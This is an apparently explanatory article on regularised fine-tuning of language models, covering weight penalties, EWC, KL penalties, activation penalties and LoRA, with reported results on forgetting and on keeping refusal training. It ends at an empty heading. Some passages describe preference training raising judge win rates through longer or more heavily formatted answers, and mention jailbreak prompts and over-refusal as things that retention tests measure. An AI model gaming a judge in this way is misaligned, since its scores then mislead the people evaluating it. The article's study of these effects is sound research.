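# Regularised fine-tuning: how weight constraints and objective penalties preserve a model's knowledge and alignment

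## What fine-tuning can damage and where a constraint can be placed

Regularised fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model under some limit on what the training can change. Developers fine-tune models to add a skill, a specialist field such as law, or a particular manner of answering. The extra training often weakens abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also undo some of the earlier training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the remedies discussed here are either objective penalties or weight constraints. An objective penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows as the model moves away from the original. A weight constraint limits the form that changes to the weights can take, which rules out some changes entirely.

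### Weights, losses and the order of training

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Much of the computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers called weights. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a list x of k numbers into a list Wx of d numbers. Each row holds the weights of one neuron, whose output is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by the matching weight.

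Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on a set of examples. At each step, an optimiser computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. It then moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Pretraining first teaches a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and gives it most of its knowledge. The pretrained model does not yet answer questions reliably. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of one that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training follows, using judgements about which of two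 answers is better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Many recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

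Leading models now go through many rounds of fine-tuning, and a company that downloads a finished model may well fine-tune it again. We therefore use "base model" to mean the model before whatever fine-tuning is under discussion, although much of the field keeps the term for models that have only been pretrained.

### Why training on new data exposes old behaviour

For a prompt x and an example answer y*, the SFT loss is

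L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(y*ₜ | x, y*₍<ₜ₎)

Here θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(…) is the probability the model gives the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is zero when the model gives every token of the example answer a probability of one. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the fine-tuning objective as a sum of such terms over every pair in the new dataset. If the dataset holds only contract summaries, no term depends on how the model answers a chemistry question or a request for malware. Two settings of the weights that summarise contracts equally well therefore have the same loss, even if the model can no longer answer chemistry questions with one of them.

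Training on contracts can also change the model's outputs for other inputs, because the same weights serve every input. In a single layer with weights W, a plain gradient step on one training input x changes W by −ηδxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's output for an older input z then shifts by −η(x·z)δ. The dot product x·z is zero only when the two inputs are perpendicular, so the step changes the output for any older input that overlaps with x. Thousands of these shifts can add up, and the loss has no term that counteracts them.

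*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that mixing the old data back in to repair the damage is rarely possible, because the pretraining data of most modern models is partly or wholly proprietary. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually has the weights but not the data, so the base model is the best available record of what to preserve.

### Knowledge, alignment quality and alignment retention

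Fine-tuning can make a model worse in at least three ways. The model may lose knowledge or skill. Its answers may match human preferences poorly after preference training, which is a failure of alignment quality. Or a later round of fine-tuning may undo its earlier safety and value training, which is a failure of alignment retention. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, and researchers test them in different ways.

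To measure how well a model keeps its knowledge and skill, researchers usually run general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, average scores over nine categories, including code, general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They also count two safety tests in the average, which shows how easily the three kinds of preservation are conflated. Retention is how much of the base model's ability and behaviour survives fine-tuning, and forgetting is the loss of that ability and behaviour.

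The choice of benchmark greatly affects how much loss is measured. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop came from tests that require the model to write something, such as a program or a worked solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. A retention claim based on multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the loss. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its scores on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and IFEval (instruction following) both rose by less than 1%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

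An average score can also hide forgetting. A model that loses a hundred correct answers and gains a hundred others keeps the same score, but users who relied on the lost answers are worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) separately counts answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and corrects both counts for guessing. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it does not know the answer, then at accuracy a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all its answers. With four options, a score of 80% therefore means that the model knows about 73% of the answers. Even after this correction, a change to a wrong answer may not mean that the knowledge is gone. The paper describes how a model specialised for code may answer a question about the US president and then continue into code, which makes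 the answer hard to extract. Small differences may also be noise. Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points for most evaluations of reasoning models, with the set-up held constant.

Alignment quality can't be checked against an answer key, so it is commonly measured by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a rival's. Judges respond to more than content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. On a scale where zero means no preference and one means always choosing markdown, four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Two human annotators, on a sample of 30 pairs, chose markdown only 57% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B also clearly preferred longer answers,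 while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. These are not the newest judges, but the problem is general. Preference training can raise a win rate merely by making answers longer or more heavily formatted.

Careful studies therefore report answer length alongside the win rate, or use length-controlled win rates, which estimate the result without the effect of length. This correction does not remove the effect of formatting. Diversity needs a separate test because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can still win many comparisons. Researchers test it by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. Fine-tuning can make answers more uniform. In the CapTrack experiments, SFT made the answers of Gemma and Llama models more than a third shorter and less varied in length.

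The usual measures of alignment retention are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the misalignment rate, which is the share of answers to a fixed set of questions that a judge marks as, say, deceptive or malicious. A refusal rate on its own can mislead badly, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly, so Thede and colleagues also test ordinary and incomplete requests. After SFT on legal data, the rate at which Gemma models complied with incomplete requests fell by 54.9% relative to the starting model, as they refused more often. Whether that counts as damage depends on the application, because refusing an incomplete request is sometimes the right response. Both rates also depend on the list of prompts. A model may decline a plainly harmful request but grant the same request when it is disguised, so Joshi and colleagues test both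 plainly harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

### Gains and losses have to be read together

Suppose a base model scores 50 on contract review and 70 on a general suite. Fine-tuning produces two candidates. Model A reaches 81 on contract review but drops to 58 on the general suite, while Model B reaches 79 and drops to 69. A ranking by target performance alone, here the contract review score, puts A first. Most people would prefer B, which scores two points lower on contract review but eleven points higher on the general suite. Retention alone is no better as a measure, because the base model retains everything without any fine-tuning.

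Joshi and colleagues found gaps close to the invented ones when they compared two SFT runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model on a tool-use task. The runs differed by 1.03 points on the target and by 9.27 points on retention. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the target gap is about one question. The runs differed only in learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step), and the run with the more aggressive settings retained less. During training, neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the settings that caused severe forgetting from those that did not.

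So if any new method beats plain SFT on retention, the reason may be that the baseline's learning rate was too high. Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the target and the change in general ability, which gives A a score of 19 and B a score of 28. They also consider setting a forgetting budget, say two points, and choosing the setting with the largest gain within it. The equal weights in the sum are a convention, and a hospital might choose others. Either rule improves on common practice. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PEFT-Arena* that evaluations of fine-tuning methods with few trainable parameters have largely stressed accuracy on the new task and overlooked retention.

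### Penalising the change or restricting it

An objective penalty changes what training minimises:

minimise L_new(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

L_new is the loss on the new data, θ₀ is the base model's weights, D measures the distance between the base and fine-tuned models, and λ is the weight of the distance penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and larger values keep the fine-tuned model closer to the base model. For any finite λ, the model can still move far from the base model if doing so reduces the loss on the new data enough.

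Choosing D is difficult. Distance between weights is easy to compute, but Joshi and colleagues got no warning from it. The usual choice in reinforcement learning is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, the reference model. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL divergence, measured only on prompts from the new task, closely tracked forgetting of older tasks (R² = 0.96). According to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, KL divergence in the outputs does not fully predict forgetting, and damage to the circuits inside the model may account for some of the rest. So decent evidence supports using a penalty on outputs to limit forgetting, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the model has forgotten little.

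A weight constraint leaves the loss as it was and narrows the search:

minimise L_new(W′) over W′ in S(W)

S(W) is a set of permitted matrices built around the original W. Fine-tuning can move freely within this set but cannot leave it, whatever the loss. Orthogonal finetuning, for instance, permits only matrices formed by multiplying W by a rotation or reflection, which, according to Hugging Face's *OFT*, keeps the angles between neurons unchanged. A developer can also combine the two kinds of limit by adding a penalty to training that is already under a constraint.

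### LoRA and the singular value decomposition

The best-known weight constraint is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced. It freezes W and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is a d by r matrix and A is an r by k matrix, with r much smaller than d or k. Only A and B are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model. The constant α sets the scale of the update. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that dividing by r makes the best learning rate roughly independent of the rank. LoRA is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), a family of methods that train a small set of parameters and leave the original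 weights frozen, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight.

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA mainly to save memory and storage. When they applied it to two kinds of attention matrix at rank r = 4, the saved file for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Any protection against forgetting is a by-product of the form of the update, which the singular value decomposition shows.

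The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The directions are the singular vectors and the strengths are the singular values. For example, the matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the input (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 5). The two inputs have length one and are perpendicular, and the outputs are also perpendicular, so the singular values are the lengths of the outputs, 10 and 5. Any other input is a mixture of these two input directions, and W stretches each part by its own factor. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, which is two for W. The product BA in LoRA has rank at most r.

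Suppose we add a rank-one update to this W, where B is the column (0, 2), A is the row (0.6, 0.8), and α/r is one. The new matrix W′ has rows (6, 8) and (−2.8, 4.6). The input (0.6, 0.8) now gives (10, 2) instead of (10, 0). The input (−0.8, 0.6) still gives (0, 5) because it is perpendicular to A. Similarly, a rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 columns leaves at least 4,080 independent input directions unaffected at that layer.

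This protection is weaker than it sounds. Real inputs are mixtures of many directions, so most of them contain some part that A picks up, and every later layer then receives altered inputs. Rank also doesn't limit the size of the update, which would still have rank one if the 2 in B were 2,000. Above all, training adjusts A to lower the loss on the new data, and nothing in plain LoRA steers it away from the directions that older abilities depend on.

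## Penalties added to the training objective

An objective penalty can supply some of the steering that plain LoRA lacks, if it measures changes that affect older abilities. Researchers have tried four main measures: how far the weights have moved, the same distance with important weights counted more heavily, the change in the model's output probabilities, and the change in its internal activations. The two weight penalties come from work on image classifiers and game-playing networks that were tiny by today's standards, and they matter now mainly for the ideas they introduced. Penalties on output probabilities are still common, and according to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2026 include one.

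### Distance from the starting weights

The simplest penalty adds up the squared distance that each weight has moved:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

Here θ₀,ᵢ is the value of weight i in the base model. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) named this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. At the time, people usually fine-tuned image classifiers with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and therefore away from what the base model had learned. L2-SP instead pulls each weight towards its base-model value. It requires storing a copy of the starting weights, and it added less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step in the network that Li and colleagues used.

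One experiment compared L2-SP with weight decay by fine-tuning classifiers on indoor scenes, dog breeds and everyday objects, then restoring the original output layer and testing the networks on their original task. Accuracy on that task fell by 14.1 to 24.1 points with weight decay and by 3.6 to 5.3 points with L2-SP. L2-SP also scored 1.1 to 4.6 points higher than weight decay on the new tasks. The comparison probably overstates L2-SP's advantage a little, because weight decay itself pulls the weights away from the base model and the retention test had no run without any decay.

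A model with a single weight t shows what the penalty does. Suppose t starts at t₀, and the loss on the new task is a parabola with its lowest point at t₁ and curvature a. Training then minimises

(a/2)(t − t₁)² + (λ/2)(t − t₀)²

The slope of this sum is a(t − t₁) + λ(t − t₀), which is zero at

t = (a·t₁ + λ·t₀)/(a + λ)

The result is a weighted average of the old value, t₀, and the new task's preferred value, t₁. With t₀ = 0, t₁ = 10 and λ = 1, the weight ends at 9 if the new task depends strongly on it (a = 9) and at about 0.9 if the task hardly depends on it (a = 0.1). Li and colleagues derive the same average for a full network, separately along each principal direction of the loss's curvature, assuming the loss is roughly quadratic.

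This formula contains no term for the old tasks. A weight that is important for the new task will move most of the way to t₁ even if an older ability depends heavily on it, while the penalty holds back other weights that could have moved without harm. Raising λ protects the first kind of weight but also restricts the second kind further.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, gives each weight its own penalty strength. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching each weight to its old value with a spring, and making the spring stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task:

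L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is an entry of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to weight i. To estimate it, one runs the base model on inputs from the old task, samples an output for each input from the model's own probabilities, and computes the gradient of that output's log probability with respect to each weight. Fᵢ is the average of the squared gradients for weight i. If Fᵢ is large, a small change in weight i would noticeably alter the outputs.

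In a simple example, two weights start at 0, and the new task's optimum is at 10 with a = 1 for both. The old task's loss has curvature 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, and the Fisher values match these curvatures. With λ = 1, EWC moves the first weight to 1 and the second to 9.1, which raises the old task's loss by 8.6. An L2-SP penalty tuned to reach the same loss on the new task moves both weights to 3.6 and raises the old task's loss by 59. EWC's advantage is this large because the example assumes that the Fisher values are exactly right.

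Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then trained it again on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network kept much of its performance on the first task but could not learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned both. In a harder test on ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned more than one game. Agents with EWC learned several, although they scored lower than ten separately trained networks would have.

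Li and colleagues also tried Fisher weighting, but it helped much less. Compared with plain L2-SP, it preserved only 0.4 to 0.6 points more accuracy on the original task and did not improve accuracy on the new tasks. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Shuffled pixels require quite different early features, whereas a network that already recognises a thousand kinds of object can distinguish dog breeds by reusing most of what it has learned.

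EWC needs the current value, old value and Fisher value of every weight. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, the last two take up 28 gigabytes. Computing the Fisher values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a separate gradient for every possible output. That is manageable with ten image classes, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position.

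Most people therefore take shortcuts, and the choice of shortcut affects the result. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared several on a series of five small image tasks. The exact calculation gave a final accuracy of 84.9%, the exact calculation on only 500 images gave 84.6%, and the shortcut that popular software libraries use gave 83.4%. With no penalty, accuracy was 69.5%. The library shortcut combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients of +3 and −3 cancel and the weight looks unimportant, even though the average of their squares is 9. On an easier benchmark, this shortcut did as well as the exact method, but only with a λ that was orders of magnitude larger, so a λ copied from another paper is of little use unless the Fisher calculation is the same.

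The Fisher values also describe only the effects of small weight changes around the starting point. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this limitation by adding random noise to an Atari agent's weights, only in directions that should not have affected the output according to the Fisher values. The noise lowered the score as much as noise shaped like the changes EWC allows, which suggests that EWC treats some weights as safe to change when they are not. Computing the Fisher values also requires old-task inputs, which someone who fine-tunes a downloaded language model usually lacks.

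### KL divergence to a reference model

A penalty on outputs avoids having to guess which weights matter. For two distributions p and q, such as the output probabilities of the reference model and of the model in training, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The order matters. Suppose that only three tokens can come next, that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that fine-tuning changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then

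KL(base‖new) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.097

KL(new‖base) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.109

The first direction is called forward KL and the second reverse KL. They are close here because no probability has changed by more than a factor of two. They differ more when a probability falls almost to zero. If the new model instead gives the tokens probabilities of 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, forward KL rises to 0.37 while reverse KL is only 0.10. If the two models' probabilities are swapped, so that the new model often produces a token that the base model almost never would, the two KL values swap too. Forward KL therefore penalises the loss of answers that the base model would have given, while reverse KL penalises new answers that were very unlikely under the base model.

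Reinforcement learning normally uses reverse KL and subtracts it from the reward:

reward(x, y) − λ · KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. There are too many possible answers y to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from the answers the model already generates during training. For each answer, they compute log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). A single estimate is noisy and can be negative. In the three-token example, drawing the first token gives −0.34 and drawing the second gives 0.69, but the average over many draws approaches 0.109.

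The penalty requires one extra pass of the reference model over each generated answer. The reference model must also be in memory, which takes another 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. LoRA makes this second copy unnecessary, since leaving out the product BA gives back the base model.

Lambert describes the penalty's main purpose as preventing over-optimisation, in which the model learns to produce repetitive or nonsensical text that an imperfect reward model scores highly. Preventing forgetting was not developers' main reason for adopting it. Direct preference optimisation has a similar limit built into its loss.

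The KL penalty is unavoidably large when the new task requires answers that the base model would rarely give. If the base model gives an answer with probability p, making that answer certain requires a reverse KL of ln(1/p), which is 0.7 for p = 0.5 and 13.8 for p = 0.000001. A strong KL penalty therefore does little to hinder fine-tuning that brings out something the model could already do, but it makes learning a new fact harder.

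### Distance between internal activations

Two models can give the same outputs on a set of prompts while computing them differently inside. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a penalty on the internal computation, which they call LDIFS. In outline, it adds

λ · average over x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; θ) − hₗ(x; θ₀)‖²

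where hₗ(x; θ) is the list of activations at layer l when the model processes input x. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and fine-tuned its image half on ten classification tasks.

Fine-tuning only CLIP's image half can misalign it with the text half, so CLIP may mislabel images that it can still distinguish. To account for this when measuring forgetting, Mukhoti and colleagues froze the fine-tuned image half, trained a linear classifier on its output for a different dataset, and compared the accuracy with that of the original CLIP. If even this classifier does worse, the features that separated the classes have deteriorated.

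By this measure, all six existing fine-tuning methods tested caused forgetting. The versions with L2-SP caused the least, and LDIFS caused less still without lowering accuracy on the new task. Penalising only the last layer was not enough, plausibly because a network can keep its final output the same for the training images while changing earlier features needed for other images.

Like a KL penalty, LDIFS needs a frozen copy of the model and an extra pass over each training input, but it also needs memory for the activations of several layers. It can also be too strict, because a change in one layer may do no harm if a later layer compensates for it. The evidence from Mukhoti and colleagues comes from image models, though safety researchers have since tried the method on language models to guard against misalignment.

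### Which inputs a penalty covers

EWC, KL and LDIFS each average over a set of inputs and protect the model's behaviour only on that set. For example, a single neuron with weights (1, 1) outputs 2 on the input (1, 1). If every new-task input is (1, 1), a penalty on changes to this output is zero for any weights that add up to 2, including (5, −3). But with those weights, the output on an older input of (1, 0) changes from 1 to 5. L2-SP doesn't use inputs. It keeps the weights close to the base model's, but doesn't guarantee the model's behaviour on any particular input.

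Like the SFT loss, a KL penalty computed only on contract prompts therefore doesn't cover requests for malware. To protect refusals directly, the developer has to compute the penalty on harmful requests as well.

When the old data is missing, the base model can generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 2 million parameters that learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after the other. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely as each new one began. When the training also included examples that the model had generated before starting the new task, it kept the old skills. Training on such self-generated text amounts, on average, to a forward KL penalty over whole sequences. OpenAI used the original data directly for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Lambert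 describes an added term that rewarded the model for predicting its pretraining text, which requires access to that text.

The four tasks in the small model were simple enough that its own samples covered them well. A large language model's samples will mostly contain common behaviour, so rare but important behaviour, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request, may hardly appear unless someone writes prompts that bring it out.

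### Whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting

Given this, the close link between KL on new-task prompts and forgetting is surprising. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the link in *RL's Razor* after comparing SFT with reinforcement learning on three tasks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use) and one robotics task. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers or successful actions and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that a poorly chosen learning rate would not decide the comparison. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their scores on general benchmarks, while the SFT models' scores fell considerably.

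To find out why, they designed a much smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, so there were many ways to solve the task perfectly.

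In this small experiment, a curve fitted to forward KL on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (the R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier). Runs with SFT and with reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Reverse KL accounted for almost as much of the variation, with an R² of 0.93. The quantities behind the other penalties accounted for much less, with an R² of 0.58 for Fisher-weighted distance between weights and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in activations. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

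Shenfeld and colleagues then tested for causation by choosing the training labels themselves. Suppose the base model, shown a 4, gives 50% to "4", 20% to "8" and 30% to odd digits. The correct distribution closest to the base model drops the odd digits and keeps the ratio between the even ones, giving "4" 71% and "8" 29%. Its reverse KL from the base model is 0.36. Always answering "8" is just as correct, but has a reverse KL of 1.61. SFT on labels drawn from the closest correct distribution forgot less than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. So SFT does not have to forget more than reinforcement learning, and in this experiment the difference came from which correct answers the model learned to give.

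This also suggests why reinforcement learning forgets little without a penalty. It trains on-policy, on answers the model currently generates, so it reinforces correct answers the model was already fairly likely to give. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this leads to the correct solution with the smallest KL from the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet the proof's conditions, and the experiments covered only language models of moderate size.

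Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but that forgetting is much more loosely linked to KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a number puzzle, and tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, including two sets of safety prompts. They compared SFT on answers from a larger model, Self-SFT on correct answers that the starting model had generated, and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For the two smallest models, they also measured forward KL from the starting model. Each cell in the table below gives the KL and then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

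| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
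| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across these 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line through the points would account for only about 27% of the variation. That figure is not strictly comparable with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who fitted curves within a single task. GRPO has both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row of the table, which is consistent with a link between the two. But between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows.

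A developer also cannot pick a safe KL on one task and apply it to another. Llama reached a KL of 70.6 on Countdown with GRPO and lost nothing, while Qwen lost 14 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of 3.0. The KL of an answer adds up over its tokens, so long answers tend to give larger values, which may explain part of the gap.

A third test was less favourable still. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset. On a second, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative, meaning that models further from the starting point tended to have forgotten less. These results are weak evidence on their own because there were only six runs for each model and dataset, but together with the table they suggest that KL is better at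 separating mild from drastic fine-tuning than at ranking methods that all move the model a long way.

The Self-SFT results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing the right labels is enough. According to the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, keeping only the correct answers from a model's own output gives the closest correct distribution. Yet Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. The most likely explanation is that a few sampled answers per prompt represent the whole distribution poorly, and that repeated training on them moves the model well past it. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but left the model short of the target score. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data worked better, matching the target accuracy of SFT with little or no forgetting and using less computation than generating them at every step.

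### What the correlation implies for a KL penalty

The correlation between low KL and low forgetting does not by itself justify adding a KL penalty, because a third factor could drive both. A high learning rate, for example, moves the model's outputs further and also causes more forgetting. The experiment with chosen labels is better evidence because it changed the distribution the model was learning, and forgetting fell. However, it used a small network and two image tasks.

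Penalising KL on the new task's prompts can also make it a worse predictor of forgetting. In most of the runs behind the correlation, the model was not trained to keep this KL low. With the penalty, training can find weights that keep the outputs stable on those prompts but change them elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty directly by running GRPO with and without it. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same either way, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that on-policy data, rather than the penalty, explains why reinforcement learning preserves older abilities.

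However, this test had little forgetting to prevent, because GRPO retains most abilities even without a penalty. *CFA* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on four text models changed average scores on other benchmarks by less than one point, though the largest single drop was 7.2%. A Qwen model trained on school mathematics refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after training. The same paper found severe forgetting in models that also process images, so the result may not extend beyond text.

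A KL penalty could help more in SFT, where forgetting is often large, but neither Chen and colleagues' comparison nor the correlations measure its effect there. For SFT, there is better evidence for training on answers close to what the model would already produce, and refreshing them as the model changes. If a developer also adds a KL penalty, it makes sense to compute it on prompts that represent the abilities and refusals worth keeping, and to test retention on different prompts.

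## Low-rank updates and protected directions

EWC and penalties on outputs or activations protect a model only on the inputs someone supplies. A weight constraint can work without old inputs because it defines the permitted changes in terms of the weights. LoRA restricts only the rank of the update, while later methods also restrict its directions or size.

### Rank limits the directions but not the size

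Even a rank-one update can be very large, as the earlier two-by-two example showed. The usual measure of an update's size is the spectral norm, its largest singular value, which is the most the update can stretch an input of length one.

In practice these updates can grow large. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on common-sense questions with LoRA and measured an update with a spectral norm of 21.46. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, doubled from 7.61 to 15.26 on ordinary web text. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention and found signs of an abrupt change from remembering to forgetting as the norm of a low-rank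 update grows.

### How much LoRA learns and forgets

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the standard comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either question-and-answer pairs (about 110,000 for code and 395,000 for mathematics) or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain their results. They measured learning with tests of writing short programs and solving school mathematics problems, and retention by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

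| Training data | Target, full | Target, LoRA | Retention, full | Retention, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the retention score of 50.9, which is for rank 64. The target scores are the best each method reached, and the retention scores do not always come from the same point in training.

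LoRA had the better trade-off on code, but on mathematics full fine-tuning learned more from raw text and forgot hardly any more. The more usual ranks of 16 and 64 forgot less than rank 256 but fell well short on code, with target scores of 35.8 and 41.7 after four passes through the question-and-answer data. Raising the rank therefore increases both learning and forgetting, at least when a model learns a single new domain. All three retention tests are multiple choice, so they may understate the damage, given what Joshi and colleagues found about tests that require writing.

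Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA on the code questions with two common regularisers, weight decay and attention dropout, which randomly ignores some attention connections during training. Both learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning, and weight decay did worse in long runs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as they did and forgot less. But people use these regularisers mainly to prevent overfitting, and neither pulls the fine-tuned model towards the base model, so the result does not show that LoRA retains more than L2-SP, EWC or a KL penalty would.

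Out of 50 programs sampled for each problem, LoRA models also produced more distinct ones than fully fine-tuned models did, though fewer than the base model.

One possible reason LoRA learns less is that full fine-tuning does not naturally make low-rank changes. Biderman and colleagues decomposed the weight changes from training on raw code and found that describing them well took ranks 10 to 100 times higher than people usually choose for LoRA. There might still be a good low-rank solution that full fine-tuning tends not to find.

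### New directions that LoRA creates

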